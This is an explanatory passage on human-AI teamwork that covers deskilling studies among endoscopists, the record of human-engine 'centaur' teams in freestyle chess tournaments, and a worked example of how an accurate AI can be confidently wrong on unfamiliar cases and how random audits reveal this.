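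The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian trial found no sign of a lasting loss among experienced doctors, but its margin of error for them is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the Polish decline.

Practice and feedback can also improve people's judgment. Unaided fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study became more accurate with practice, and Berger and colleagues found better team results in studies that combined feedback with explanations. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own.

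The effect on people's skill may therefore depend on how an organization arranges the work. People who receive only the AI's doubtful cases lose routine practice, and they get little feedback if they never learn the right answers. A clinic could have its doctors diagnose some ordinary cases unaided and then show them the results. Their unaided diagnoses would also let the clinic check whether having the AI defer to them still helps.

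### Chess with engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with a machine that is stronger than they are. In *freestyle* tournaments, players may use any chess programs (*engines*) they like. Some entrants let an engine play by itself, while others, called *centaurs*, choose moves with the help of engines. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in a series of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Centaur players said they could tell where they were better than their engine, although it was stronger overall.

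By 2014 the centaurs' advantage over engines was smaller. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports on a tournament that Nickel directed, with 30 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines, winning 24, losing 13 and drawing 59, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. If the two sides were equally strong, wins and losses would split at least that unevenly about one time in ten.

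Centaurs played White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. That explains little of their lead, because they would still have scored about 54% with equal numbers of games as White and Black. But they had no lead against a private engine that ran on unusually powerful computers. Each side won 4 of those 30 games, and the other 22 were draws.

One centaur chess game shows what a person could still add. Black had a winning move, but several engines rated it as roughly a draw because it required a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. Black trusted the engines and played something else. Black's opponent, also a centaur, had noticed the move's strength while looking at a different engine's analysis. In later tests, one leading engine took three minutes to find the win, and another showed no sign of it for 80 minutes. Someone who knew which line to examine more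 deeply could have found it sooner.

Three years later, it was hard to see any advantage for centaurs. The best source, a forum thread by two participants, Ozymandias and Steamhammer, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, includes an unofficial ranking after about 20 rounds. Among entrants with at least 15 games in one mode, engines playing alone took the top two places and centaurs the next four, but only 22 rating points separated the six. The leading entrants drew about nine games in ten.

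This is weak evidence. Ozymandias, who compiled the ranking, changed some results by hand, and centaurs and engines were sometimes confused in the tournament's records. The many draws also make it hard for either side to show an advantage, much as the possible gain from deferral shrinks when an AI makes few errors.

These records don't give an exact date for the end of the human contribution. They also don't compare a person working with an engine to that same engine alone, because centaurs could consult several engines on several computers, and people prepared the opening moves for the engines that played by themselves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that the human contribution can move to a different part of the task as machines improve. Preparing openings and choosing which engines to consult are examples. Shoresh also found a high potential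 for gains in simulations that paired an engine with a program trained to play like a human, but no people took part.

### When new kinds of cases appear

Even a very accurate AI can do worse than people on a kind of case that was missing from its training data. Pedersen and colleagues raise this possibility for patients with inflammatory bowel disease, whose precancerous tissue can look different. An AI trained on ordinary polyps may not recognize this tissue. A doctor who knows how the disease changes the bowel might, although people can also misjudge new kinds of cases.

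An AI's confidence may not reveal its errors on unfamiliar cases. It reflects how features of past cases related to the right answers, and those relationships may not hold for new cases, so the AI can be confidently wrong when an unfamiliar case happens to resemble a familiar one. A system that marks suspicious tissue in the bowel gives even less warning, because when it misses something, the screen looks the same as when the bowel is healthy.

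Suppose an AI is 99% accurate on familiar cases and gives every answer 99% confidence. Then a new kind of case begins to make up 2% of the total. The AI gets 60% of these right, still with 99% confidence, and people get 80% right:

| Cases | Number | AI confidence | AI errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98,000 | 99% | 980 | 19,600 |
| New | 2,000 | 99% | 800 | 400 |

Deferring the new cases to people would prevent 400 errors, but no confidence threshold can separate them from the rest. Overall accuracy falls only from 99% to 98.2%, so someone monitoring the average might not notice, even though the new cases account for 45% of the AI's errors.

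Checking a random 1,000 of the 100,000 cases would turn up about 20 new ones, with around 8 errors among them. At the AI's usual accuracy, 20 cases would rarely contain more than one error. Anyone who sorted the errors by type of case would easily see the pattern, and the team could then send that type to people until the developers had retrained the AI on it.
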